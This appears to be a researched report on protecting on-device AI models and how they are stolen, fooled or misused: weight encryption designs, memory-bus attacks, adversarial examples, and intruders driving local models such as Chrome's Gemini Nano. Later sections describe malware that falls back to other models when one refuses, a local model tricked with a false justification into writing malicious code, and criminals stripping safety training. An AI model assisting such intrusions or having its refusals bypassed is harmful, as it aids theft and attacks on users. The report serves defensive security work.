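The keystream has to be different at every address. If two blocks shared a keystream, an attacker could combine their encrypted versions to cancel it out, leaving the difference between the two original blocks. Neural networks often contain long runs of zeros, and wherever one block was all zeros, the difference would be the other block's weights.

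Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed, but nobody has built the chip. The projection uses timings from existing processors and leaves out some of the delays in real memory. The design also requires each block of weights to be at the memory address the developer encrypted it for, but phones don't usually guarantee where a file will end up in memory.

Tessera keeps weights secret but doesn't detect changes to them. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker who can write to the memory could therefore damage the model, or perhaps make it give wrong outputs for particular inputs, without reading the weights. Naskar considers this the most important gap to close before anyone puts the design into a product.

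### Attacks on the memory itself

Two attacks published in 2025 raised doubts about TEEs in general. Both use a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between a computer's memory module and its slot. Intel's and AMD's server TEEs encrypt what they store in memory, so an attacker who taps the connection sees only scrambled data. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result.

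*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals secret keys from Intel's security software. When the software signs a message, it looks up a series of entries in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like in encrypted form, then watched which entries the processor fetched, which revealed the key piece by piece. Their equipment, built from second-hand parts, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a machine's owner already has.

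Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally at first and then redirects requests for protected memory to addresses the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel says this lets the attacker read and write memory that its SGX technology is supposed to protect. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. It works only with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5.

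Deterministic encryption would not directly reveal a model's weights in most cases. An attacker can identify an encrypted value only when there are few possible values to compare it with, as in the signing table. AES encrypts 16 bytes together, and sixteen 8-bit weights have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. The stolen signing key is the bigger danger. A maker's server might send a model's decryption key only to a device that proves it has a genuine TEE, and an ordinary computer can fake that proof with the stolen signing key.

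The chip companies don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because it doesn't promise that its TEE will stop physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) takes the opposite view, that such hardware should withstand physical access. AMD's position, like Nvidia's advice on electromagnetic attacks, makes sense for a guarded data centre but not for a product that a customer takes home.

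Neither attack carries over directly to phones. The researchers demonstrated them on computers with removable memory, while phone makers solder the memory in place, often right on top of the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker who tapped a phone's memory could read the weights without breaking any encryption. Wang and colleagues say TZ-LLM isn't meant to stop such attacks. They also mention cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads memory chips that still hold data after the power goes off.

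Better hardware is possible, but it is not coming soon. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's older TEE for consumer processors changed its encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Arm has designed a successor to TrustZone that can encrypt memory, but no production hardware was available when Sakurai tested his software with it in 2026. Sakurai proposes a certificate showing which organisation looks after a machine, so that users can insist on a machine in a guarded building. This may help cloud customers but would not help a phone maker.

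### Which attackers each design stops

All these designs depend on the device starting up with the right software. If an attacker can replace the TEE's program, the replacement will decrypt the weights for them. The voltage attack that exposed the weight key in Tesla's computers broke this assumption, and Tessera explicitly treats such attacks as out of scope.

| What the owner can do | Whole model in the TEE (TZ-LLM) | Disguised weights outside the TEE | Weights decrypted on the way to the AI chip (Tessera) |
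|---|---|---|---|
| Control the ordinary operating system | Stopped, unless the TEE's software has a flaw | Not stopped by the schemes that Collapse broke | Stopped in theory |
| Read the memory chips or their wiring | Not stopped | Not stopped, since the disguised weights are already visible | Stopped in theory |
| Disturb the startup or measure the chip's signals | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
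| Train a surrogate on the model's answers | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Running the whole model in the TEE is the strongest of the three options for a phone maker today, because it uses hardware that phones already have and defeats the easy software attacks used to copy models from many apps. A thief would then need laboratory skills or a flaw in the TEE.

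## What can someone do with a stolen copy?

A thief can run a stolen model in a competing product, and a Chinese court found in 2025 that one company had done this. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a copy helps an attacker find inputs that fool the same model on other people's devices, though very few real attackers seem to have tried it. The evidence that attackers can extract private training data from a copy is much weaker. A copy of a general assistant is worth little because similar models are free, but a copy of a model that checks faces or detects fraud can be dangerous even if nobody would pay for it.

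### Running the model in a rival product

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has an effect that turns people into cartoon characters in real time. The company trained the model behind the effect on artists' hand-drawn characters and matching real-life data. B612, a camera app operated by Yiruike, later added a similar effect, and Douyin sued. The court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. On March 31, 2025, an appeal court upheld the ruling that Yiruike had used Douyin's architecture and parameters without permission, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

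Two companies might choose the same architecture independently, but separate training runs almost never produce the same weights, so matching weights are strong evidence of copying. National Law Review's account doesn't explain how Yiruike got the model. The case therefore shows that a copied model can work in a rival's product, but not that anyone extracted it from a phone.

A thief often needs more than the model file. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, found 960 models in 568 apps and could load 587 of the models (61%) outside their apps. Some of the others depended on private software or a licence check. In 35 of the 47 apps that checked licences, the researchers could not get any output from the model. But AppLock, an app with about a million downloads, used a commercial face-liveness model without a licence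 check. Deng and colleagues concluded that a thief could copy that model and its supporting software to build another face-detection app without paying for a licence.

### Looking for private training data

Training data shapes a model's weights, so a copy might reveal something about the data. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a meaningless image and adjusts it until the model places it in one category with high confidence. If the category is a single person's face, the result may resemble that person. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

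*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes a failed attempt at model inversion on an Android classifier that detects nudity and other sensitive content. The researchers think it failed because the training images in each category were too varied to produce one recognisable picture, and because the categories overlapped.

The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes two successful attacks on private data, but both relied on information that a thief wouldn't get from a finished model. In one, a server that coordinated training across wearable devices could identify which user a sample of movement data came from, with up to 92% accuracy. Such a server receives updates from each user's device during training, which a thief never sees. In the other, researchers reconstructed recognisable images from a network's intermediate results, after as many as 42 layers.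 That attack reveals the data a device is processing, not the data used to train the model.

### Retraining the copy

Most phone models come in a format that can only run them, not train them. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a tool that automatically converted 92.6% of 244 phone models back into a trainable form. Some makers instead compile the model into program code, which is harder to reverse, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy. Unusual designs may be harder to recover.

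A thief who can retrain a model can adapt it to another task or remove its restrictions. If the maker trained a language model to refuse certain requests, that behaviour is in the weights, and further training can change it. If a separate filter blocks the requests, the thief can run the model without it. But someone who wants an unrestricted assistant has little reason to steal one, because they can start from a free public model.

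The thief could also put a hidden trigger into the copy and distribute it in a counterfeit app, though victims would have to install that app. In one study in the review, researchers tried to add a trigger-detecting branch to models from 116 real Android apps and succeeded with 54.

### Why the weights help an attacker fool the model

Training uses gradients, which show how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation can show how much the error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and alters the input in whatever direction increases the error. In the simplest version, the altered input is

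*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*),

where *x* is the original input, *L* is the error, ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the input, and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any one number.

A simplified example shows why such small changes can work. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number ranges from 0 to 1, and a model multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, increasing it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.04. A real network is more complicated, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

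An attacker without the weights has to estimate these directions from the model's answers or from a surrogate model. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks through surrogates succeeded 10.23% of the time, compared with 89.03% for attacks on models that REOM converted. The attacks on converted models also needed changes only a hundredth as large.

These rates are for models the researchers had already prepared. Deng and colleagues first tried standard attacks on 245 distinct models from apps and could directly defeat only 16 (6.53%). They counted a model as defeated if they could fool it with altered versions of at least 80% of the test images. The number rose to 116 (47.35%) after they worked out how each app prepared its inputs and what the outputs meant, and queried the models they could not load.

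### What quantization hides

Quantization might seem to protect a model, because the phone stores rounded whole numbers instead of the original weights. But the file also has to include the numbers needed to interpret them. In the most common method, each weight is approximately

*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*),

where *q* is the stored whole number, *s* is the size of one step and *z* is the whole number that stands for zero. With *s* = 0.02, *z* = 10 and *q* = 35, the weight is 0.02 × (35 − 10) = 0.5. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so the original was between 0.49 and 0.51, unless it was outside the range the format can store.

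The attacker doesn't need the exact original weights, because the phone also runs on the rounded ones. Rounding does interfere with gradients, because a rounded calculation changes in sudden steps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Converting the weights back to decimals gives the attacker a smooth copy. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between their smooth copy and the quantized model.

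Deng and colleagues found that attacks on quantized models succeeded 5–10% less often. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody could convert phone models in Google's format back to the trainable version. REOM largely removed that obstacle two years later.

### SafetyCore

SafetyCore, the Android service that Guyomard and colleagues studied, lets apps check images for nudity and other sensitive content without sending them to a server. Google introduced it in November 2024. At the time of the study, only Google Messages used it, to blur suspicious images and show a warning.

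The researchers found the model unencrypted on a phone, converted it and used its gradients to alter three harmless pictures. When they sent the pictures to an Android device, Google Messages blurred them and warned of possible nudity. The same method should stop the app from blurring an explicit image, but they chose not to illustrate that for ethical reasons.

They conclude that an attacker could fully bypass the filter on any Android device, because all the devices share one model. That goes further than their published examples, which come from one version of the service and show only the less harmful kind of mistake. They acknowledge that altered images may stop working when the model changes. All three authors work for Skyld AI, which sells protection for on-device models and so benefits if developers worry about unprotected ones. The blurred pictures are still good evidence that an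 attack prepared on a copy can work in the real app.

Deng and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a nudity classifier that 19 social and video apps shared, one of which had more than 10 million installations. They altered a photograph of a dog so that the model classified it as unsuitable.

### From one device to the rest

In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues found that most defences fail once an attacker has opened another device with the same model. They designed a system called VeilNN that gives each user a different version of the model by adding units, slightly altering the weights, and splitting, adding or merging layers. Each version is supposed to do the task almost as well as the original, but to make different mistakes from the other versions when someone alters the input.

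The researchers tested VeilNN on standard image networks and public image collections, not on phones or commercial apps. They prepared attacks on one version and measured how often those attacks worked on another.

| Model the attacker has | Model the attacker wants to fool | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's original | The version on a device | 80.03% |
| The version on one device | The version on another device | 45.51% |
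| The version on one device | The maker's original | 41.61% |

The maker therefore has to keep the original secret. This could be a problem for a maker that made only small changes to a public model, since the attacker may already have something close to the original.

VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% of attacks across five kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues call this a 49.19% reduction in the success rate, but they measured the share of attacks that failed, so slightly more than half still worked. The share stopped fell from 57% to 35% as the changes to the input grew. Retraining the model for each device stopped between 30% and 44%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs so that it resists them, stopped none, because the attacker had a copy of the hardened model. VeilNN reduced accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 3.29%.

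These figures are for one attempt per image. If each attempt has a 45.51% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes three will succeed at least once 84% of the time. So VeilNN is most useful against someone who wants to fool many phones with a single image. It does little against a fraudster who only needs to pass an identity check on their own phone, because they can extract and study the exact version they need to fool.

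### Do attackers need a copy?

Gmail gives an idea of how much an exact copy helps an attacker. It uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so an attacker could get an exact copy without stealing anything. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. Google then deployed a defended version that relies on keeping some details secret. An attacker with ample resources could fool this version only 20% of the time, even by changing 50 bytes. Such secrets are much easier to keep on a server than on a customer's phone.

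Even so, Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real attackers used gradients to cause harm. The usual explanation is that easier methods exist, such as making random changes until one works. An attacker may also be able to use public models instead of a stolen copy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered images using several public models, and the images fooled closed commercial systems. For example, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both confidently answered that an original photograph and its altered version showed different people.

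A stolen copy also doesn't let an attacker control the input to someone else's phone, the obstacle that Huang and colleagues stress. This obstacle matters much less when the attacker normally supplies the input, as with a spam filter, a malware scanner or an identity check.

### The gap in the research on defences

In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 6 of the 17 attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the 44 defence papers did. The real imbalance is probably less extreme. The review covers one database up to December 2025, and its search for defences included terms such as "obfuscation" and "trusted execution" but not "robustness" or "adversarial training", so it would have missed general research on making models harder to fool. Its summary of one defence, FakeNN, mentions adversarial attacks as a target. In 2022, Deng and colleagues tried several existing defences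 on 20 app models, and adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 37.5%. Adversarial training would not help much against an attacker who can copy the hardened model and start again, as the VeilNN tests showed.

Hiding a model's weights makes gradient attacks harder, so work on protecting intellectual property also helps defend against them. But the model is just as easy to fool once someone gets a copy.

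### When a copy is worth little, and when it isn't

General assistants are the clearest case of models that are hardly worth stealing. Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million devices (Android Developers Blog, 2026), so a thief could easily find a copy. But a rival can legally build a phone assistant on Gemma 4, the public base of Gemini Nano 4, because its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use (The Decoder, *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*). Stealing Gemini Nano 4 would gain the rival only Google's own improvements, and it would risk a lawsuit. Someone looking for inputs that fool the assistant could also start with Gemma.

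The same is true of the many small app models that developers adapted from free ones. Any copy also loses value as the maker releases better versions.

This argument is much weaker for models that make security decisions. Deng and colleagues estimated that 20–30% of the 245 models in their study did security-critical work, including 23 for face recognition, 14 for reading identity cards and 2 for detecting malware. A fraudster can't use a free face-recognition model to find out exactly which disguise a particular bank's app will accept. With a copy of the bank's model, the fraudster can test thousands of disguises at home, without any failed attempts for the bank to notice. The same goes for a fraud check that runs on the phone. How much the copy helps depends on what else the bank checks, particularly on its own servers.

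A driving model may be hard for a rival to reuse, but an attacker with a working copy could test altered signs or road markings in private, without the car that Tencent's researchers needed. Deng and colleagues attacked the traffic-light detector in Nexar, a dashcam app with about a million downloads. They trained a surrogate model on 50,000 of the detector's outputs and used it to alter ten images, eight of which also fooled the detector. With an exact copy, they would not have needed the surrogate. They did not test the images on a road, where distance, lighting and movement would make the attack harder.

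## How can an embedded model be misused without being copied?

An intruder who has broken into a computer can use the AI model installed there, for example to find files that contain passwords. Two researchers showed in November 2026 that Chrome's Gemini Nano can do simple tasks of this kind when given exact instructions. Attackers have already tried to run their tools on AI servers that other people left open to the internet, but there is no confirmed public case of malware using a model it found on a victim's phone or PC.

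### Why an intruder would want a model

After breaking into a computer, an intruder still has to find out what it holds, decide what is worth taking and get it out, a stage called post-exploitation. Ordinary malware follows fixed rules, such as copying every password saved in the browser, because reading each victim's files would take a person too long. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models remove this limit. Malware with a model could search one victim's documents for blackmail material, or imitate another victim's writing style in messages to that person's subordinates.

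The AI-equipped malware that Cisco's Talos research group described in autumn 2026 gets this help from remote services. One program, CLOSEDQUORUM, queries four commercial models on whether to steal data, inject code or make itself permanent, and acts on the majority answer. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) notes that the copy Talos examined contained only placeholder account keys, so nobody saw it run against a live target.

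VOLTA-AUTODOXER looks more like a finished product. It collects passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, shopping receipts and food-delivery orders, then sends a summary to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The program includes instructions for the model to rank the victim's assets by how easily a thief could turn them into money. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by default and tries two other models if the reply looks like a refusal, according to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026).

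OpenRouter can cancel the account key that VOLTA needs, and a company could notice or block the requests VOLTA sends over the victim's network connection. Neither measure would stop the theft, because VOLTA can still send its buyer the stolen data without the AI's assessment, as Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports.

Malware that uses a model already on the victim's computer needs no account with a model provider and sends no traffic to one. Malware could also carry its own model, but a file of several gigabytes is hard to deliver unnoticed. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) therefore asks whether a much smaller model, carried inside the malware, could perform the same tasks.

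### Using whatever the victim has installed

Intruders have long relied on software already on a computer, such as its scripting tools, because security products tend to trust it. This is known as living off the land. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that 6 in 10 of its detections in 2023 involved such methods. The paper extends the idea to language models.

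In one demonstration, a script looked for AI software on the computer it had reached. The script described the functions it needed but contained none of the harmful code. A local model, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, wrote that code while the script ran, so a scanner checking the original file for known malicious code would find none. The finished program secretly deleted files from a collection of training data and set itself to run whenever the computer started.

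The intruder can't choose which model the victim has, and some models refuse to help. Gemma refused an openly malicious request until the team supplied a false justification. It wrote the separate pieces of the program more readily, since deleting a file or starting a program automatically is also ordinary administrative work. Oesch and colleagues still regard refusals as a useful layer of security, and advise organisations to treat models without them as a risk. They describe their work as a preliminary proof of concept and give no success rate. The attack works only on computers whose owners have set up a language model themselves, which limits the number of possible victims.

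### Gemini Nano as an intruder's assistant

Chrome removes that limit by bringing a model to ordinary computers, whose owners may not know it is there. In *Living off the Local Model*, William Fleshman of the Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of Nvidia consider an intruder who has gained a user's access to a computer, perhaps through a phishing email, but has no administrator rights. They tested Gemini Nano on one laptop, under Windows and Linux. The model took about 1.4 seconds to process a prompt with the graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it.

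A language model only produces text, so the researchers wrote a short script to act on its answers. The script gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file. The model replies with the name of a tool and the tool's inputs. The script runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again. The conversation can hold only 9,216 tokens, so the model soon loses access to earlier results unless the script saves them elsewhere.

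| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find files that contain credentials | 500 code files, half of them with realistic decoys instead | Recall 0.93, precision 0.65 |
| Detect any personal data in an email | Emails from the Enron company | F₁ 0.92 |
| Detect contact details, financial data or government identifiers | The same emails | F₁ 0.74 |
| Classify a photograph | 250 images in 10 categories | 98% correct |
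| Call the right tool in the right way, or none if none applies | 840 requests | 86% correct |

Recall (*R*) is the share of real credential files that the model flagged, and precision (*P*) is the share of flagged files that contained real credentials. F₁ combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is 0.77 for the credential test. The model missed few real credential files but also flagged about half of the decoy files, which contained things like placeholder passwords.

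When the researchers replaced the decoys with ordinary library code, precision rose to 0.90 with the same recall. They consider this test closer to a real computer, where most files contain nothing resembling a secret. But precision depends on how common credentials are. If half the files in this second test contained credentials, as in the first, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. On a computer with 10,000 files, 20 of which contain credentials, it would find about 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag about 1,030 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged files would contain credentials. The intruder would still need to check only about a tenth of the files. At one prompt per file, the search would take about four hours with the laptop's graphics processor.

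The other scores need caution too. Another AI model labelled the emails, so those figures measure agreement between two models. The photographs belong to categories that are easy to tell apart. In the tool test, when a suitable tool was available, Gemini Nano was correct 90% of the time with a single tool and 92% of the time when it had to choose among several. When no tool suited the request, it was correct only 75% of the time and otherwise invented a plausible-looking call.

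### A weak planner that follows instructions well

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password from a sticky note in a webcam picture, use it to open an encrypted archive, look through the five files inside and copy the one that contained a private key. The webcam picture was artificial, and the other four files were harmless things such as a budget and a résumé.

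When given the open-ended goal of recovering any credentials, the model completed the operation in 60% of trials. It carried out individual steps reliably, but it repeated actions and did not always identify the credentials it found as what it should copy. The researchers then gave it a numbered plan and had their script track which steps were finished, and it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%).

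In all nine failures, the model made mistakes in carrying out the task. In two, it found the key but copied the to-do list instead. In the other seven, it misread the password, failed to open the archive and tried again. By the time it got the password right, it had too few steps left to finish.

Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is unreliable at planning but reliable at carrying out someone else's plan. The results support the first half better than the second, because one failure in about five is still a lot for an intruder who may get only one chance. The experiment also can't show which change helped most, because the second version added the plan and the checklist and also named the key as the target, where the first had asked for any credentials.

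The plan also contained the most useful information, namely that the password was on a note on the desk and that an archive required it. An intruder who knows this much has already done much of the exploring and could probably finish by hand in a few minutes. The model would save more effort if the intruder wanted to repeat the routine on hundreds of similar computers or sort through far more files than a person could read. The 60% result is a better indication of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar computer, but even that result came from a small, tidy test with one archive and six tools.

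Better models should narrow this gap. Chrome had version 3 of Gemini Nano at the time of the tests, and Google has good reason to make later versions better at reading, summarising and acting on web content. An intruder needs the same abilities and would get the improvements free. Microsoft also supplies small models with Edge and some Windows PCs, so the problem isn't confined to Chrome.

### Why Google declined to fix it

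Chrome first downloads the model only after a user interacts with the page requesting it. Fleshman and Lucas found that an intruder could get past this check and reported it to Google in November 2026. Google marked the report "Won't Fix".

That decision follows from a general policy. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, says that no application can defend against someone who runs software with the user's privileges. Such a person can already read the user's files, email them elsewhere and alter the browser. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* likewise says that reports of local attacks on Edge don't qualify for rewards.

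The policy does cover attackers who haven't yet got that far. Fleshman and Lucas mention an earlier flaw that let a browser extension with only basic permissions take over Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the camera, microphone and local files. A website can also learn something about a visitor's hardware from how fast the built-in model runs, which may help track that visitor. The Chromium project treats such tracking as a privacy bug that it will try to fix.

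Google's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a stronger check before the download would only delay an intruder who controls everything around it. But Fleshman and Lucas point out that the policy makes Chrome more attractive to intruders, who can expect weaknesses of this kind to stay unfixed. Without asking Google to change its threat model, they suggest that browsers tell a company's administrators which websites use the model and how often, and show users when it is running, as browsers already do for the camera. An intruder might be able to suppress the on-screen notice, but a report that had already reached the company's servers would be harder to erase.

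### What organisations can do

Companies can switch the model off. Fleshman and Lucas examined four settings that an administrator can apply to every copy of Chrome in an organisation, and found that only the two governing the AI features fully prevented misuse. One makes the model unavailable to websites, and the other deletes it and blocks further downloads. Both also disable legitimate features, and both are off by default. A US military security guide for Chrome requires the second setting, according to STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025). Deleting the file without blocking downloads doesn't work, because Chrome downloads it again, as Windows Central reports.

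Even these settings don't guarantee protection. The Chromium project does not consider company policies a security boundary, except on ChromeOS, so it generally wouldn't treat a way round them as a security flaw. The settings are still worth having if nobody in the organisation uses the model, because an intruder would have to get round the policy and download several gigabytes, which is easier to notice than a few prompts.

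Organisations that keep the model have to watch for misuse on the computer itself. One warning sign is a script starting Chrome, which a person normally does. The researchers propose monitoring for this but haven't tested it on a company's real logs, where legitimate automated testing might set off false alarms. Windows Defender flagged one version of their script because its screen capture and mouse control resembled a known hacking kit, but it missed the smaller version they used for the simulated operation. Stolen files also have to leave the computer eventually, so network monitoring is still useful even though it can't detect the model's own work.

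Oesch and colleagues recommend recording and filtering the prompts that local models receive, and restricting the tools those models can use. A company can do this for a model server it runs itself, but for a model inside a browser it would depend on the browser's maker to provide the records.

### Hijacked model servers

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack program that looks for other people's AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. Its operators had sent their full instructions to a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI server. In the instructions, they listed about 74 tools and told the model to scan for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model would pay for the computing, and the attackers would avoid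 a ban from a commercial provider.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the honeypot did not run any of the tools. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for open servers, attempts to use stolen keys and similar probes. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't say how many attackers were involved or how many victims they compromised. The finding therefore shows what the operators wanted a hijacked model to do, but not that it worked.

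Other companies have caught similar attempts. Zenity Labs recorded three operators using its decoy servers for offensive tools between March and May 2026, and its *Proof Over Prediction* says one targeted a live French shopping site. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used an exposed server in June to develop an automated hacking tool rather than resell the access. The tool's targets were all on a private practice network, and Clark acknowledges that its purpose might be legitimate, although the attacker had no right to use the server.

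All these attackers targeted model servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Most of the cases involve Ollama, a popular program that runs language models on the user's own hardware and requires no password by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 such servers in 130 countries. About half could take automated actions as well as generate text. The 175,000 could include hobbyists' home computers if their owners had opened them to the internet.

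Unlike the exposed servers, Gemini Nano in Chrome doesn't accept requests from the internet at large, so an intruder has to get into the computer first. The count of those servers therefore doesn't show how many browser models are at risk. Symantec's evidence comes closest to household devices in a second request to the honeypot, which contained a script apparently written for the servers behind smart cameras. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the script was meant to hide mining software on those servers. The software would have used the devices' processors, not any AI model on board.

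### Has real malware used a victim's own model?

The nearest known case is SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread in early 2026 through npm, a public library of software packages for programmers. It contained settings for using an Ollama model on the infected computer to rewrite the worm's code, which would have made each copy look different to a scanner. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* says the observed samples never ran this feature, and SC Media reports that it was fully disabled.

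The North Korean group Kimsuky ran local models on its own infrastructure and used none from its victims' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* explains that this let the group process documents without sending them to an outside AI company.

Investigators could have missed real cases. Sophos (2026) warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security companies collect, and a model running inside Chrome also leaves no record with a provider. But malware that used such a model would normally have to contain its prompts, and Talos finds AI-equipped malware partly by searching files for prompts. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare.

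Attackers also have little need for a weak local model while stronger ones are easy to access. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos studied logs hackers had accidentally exposed and found that they mostly used closed commercial models and easily got around the safeguards. Models like Gemini Nano would become more attractive to them if providers got better at cutting off abusive accounts.

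## Is there a black market in stolen models?

Criminals sell a lot of stolen access to AI models, but there appears to be no public record of anyone selling a model extracted from a consumer device. Copies of one such model, Google's Gemini Nano, appeared on a public website for free in 2024.

Reports of a black market in AI tend to conflate four trades: model weights, logins to models that stay on the provider's servers, chatbots advertised to criminals, and used hardware that happens to contain a model. Someone who buys a login or a chatbot subscription gets answers but no copy of the model, so those prices are a poor guide to what a copy would sell for.

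### Stolen access

A company that uses a hosted model sends an API key with each request, a code that identifies which customer to charge. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the company's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports what Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant learned about Jet Night, a service that resells such access. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that price, about $2 a call, a $60 subscription would cover only 30 calls. Google believes that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

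Other sellers offer bigger discounts on access, up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. In 2024, stolen credentials sold for around $10 to $15, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*. Average prices for AI accounts have more than doubled this year, according to Google figures reported in SecurityBrief US.

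Some of this cheap access comes from abusing free offers rather than stealing from customers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a service called Poison Claude that collects $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business and sells the use of them. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

The evidence for this trade is good because victims receive bills and investigators have examined the break-ins. Most of the price figures come from sellers' advertisements, though, and Kirk's employer, Okta, sells login security. The trade also depends on access that the provider can cut off, which it can't do with a copied model. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

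### Chatbots for criminals

Sellers also advertise chatbots with no safety rules, often claiming to have built a special model. The security company Positive Technologies and Russia's ITMO University studied the WormGPT service and found that it ran Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download for free. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that about 200 of WormGPT's more than 4,000 registered accounts had a paid subscription. The researchers had the service's leaked source code, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. They found that advertised features such as generating self-changing viruses did not exist, and that the chatbot mostly retold public articles about security.

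The security company BI.ZONE estimates in Vedomosti that basic subscriptions to such services cost $20 to $50 a month, and the most expensive cost $1,000. Customer numbers are less certain. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a breach of WormGPT exposed about 19,000 users, but this WormGPT may be a different service with the same name.

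Other sellers have also built their services on existing models. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, a criminal service built from public models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. The makers of another service, Xanthorox, claimed to have their own model, but Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports that the service ran on commercial models.

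None of these sellers needed to steal any weights. Their customers pay for convenience, or because they don't know that similar models are free. More skilled criminals increasingly do without these services. The security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums and found a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models, according to a summary by Help Net Security. Forum members can remove the safety training from these models and run them on rented servers. A small model extracted from a phone would add little to what these criminals already have.

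### Weights held for ransom

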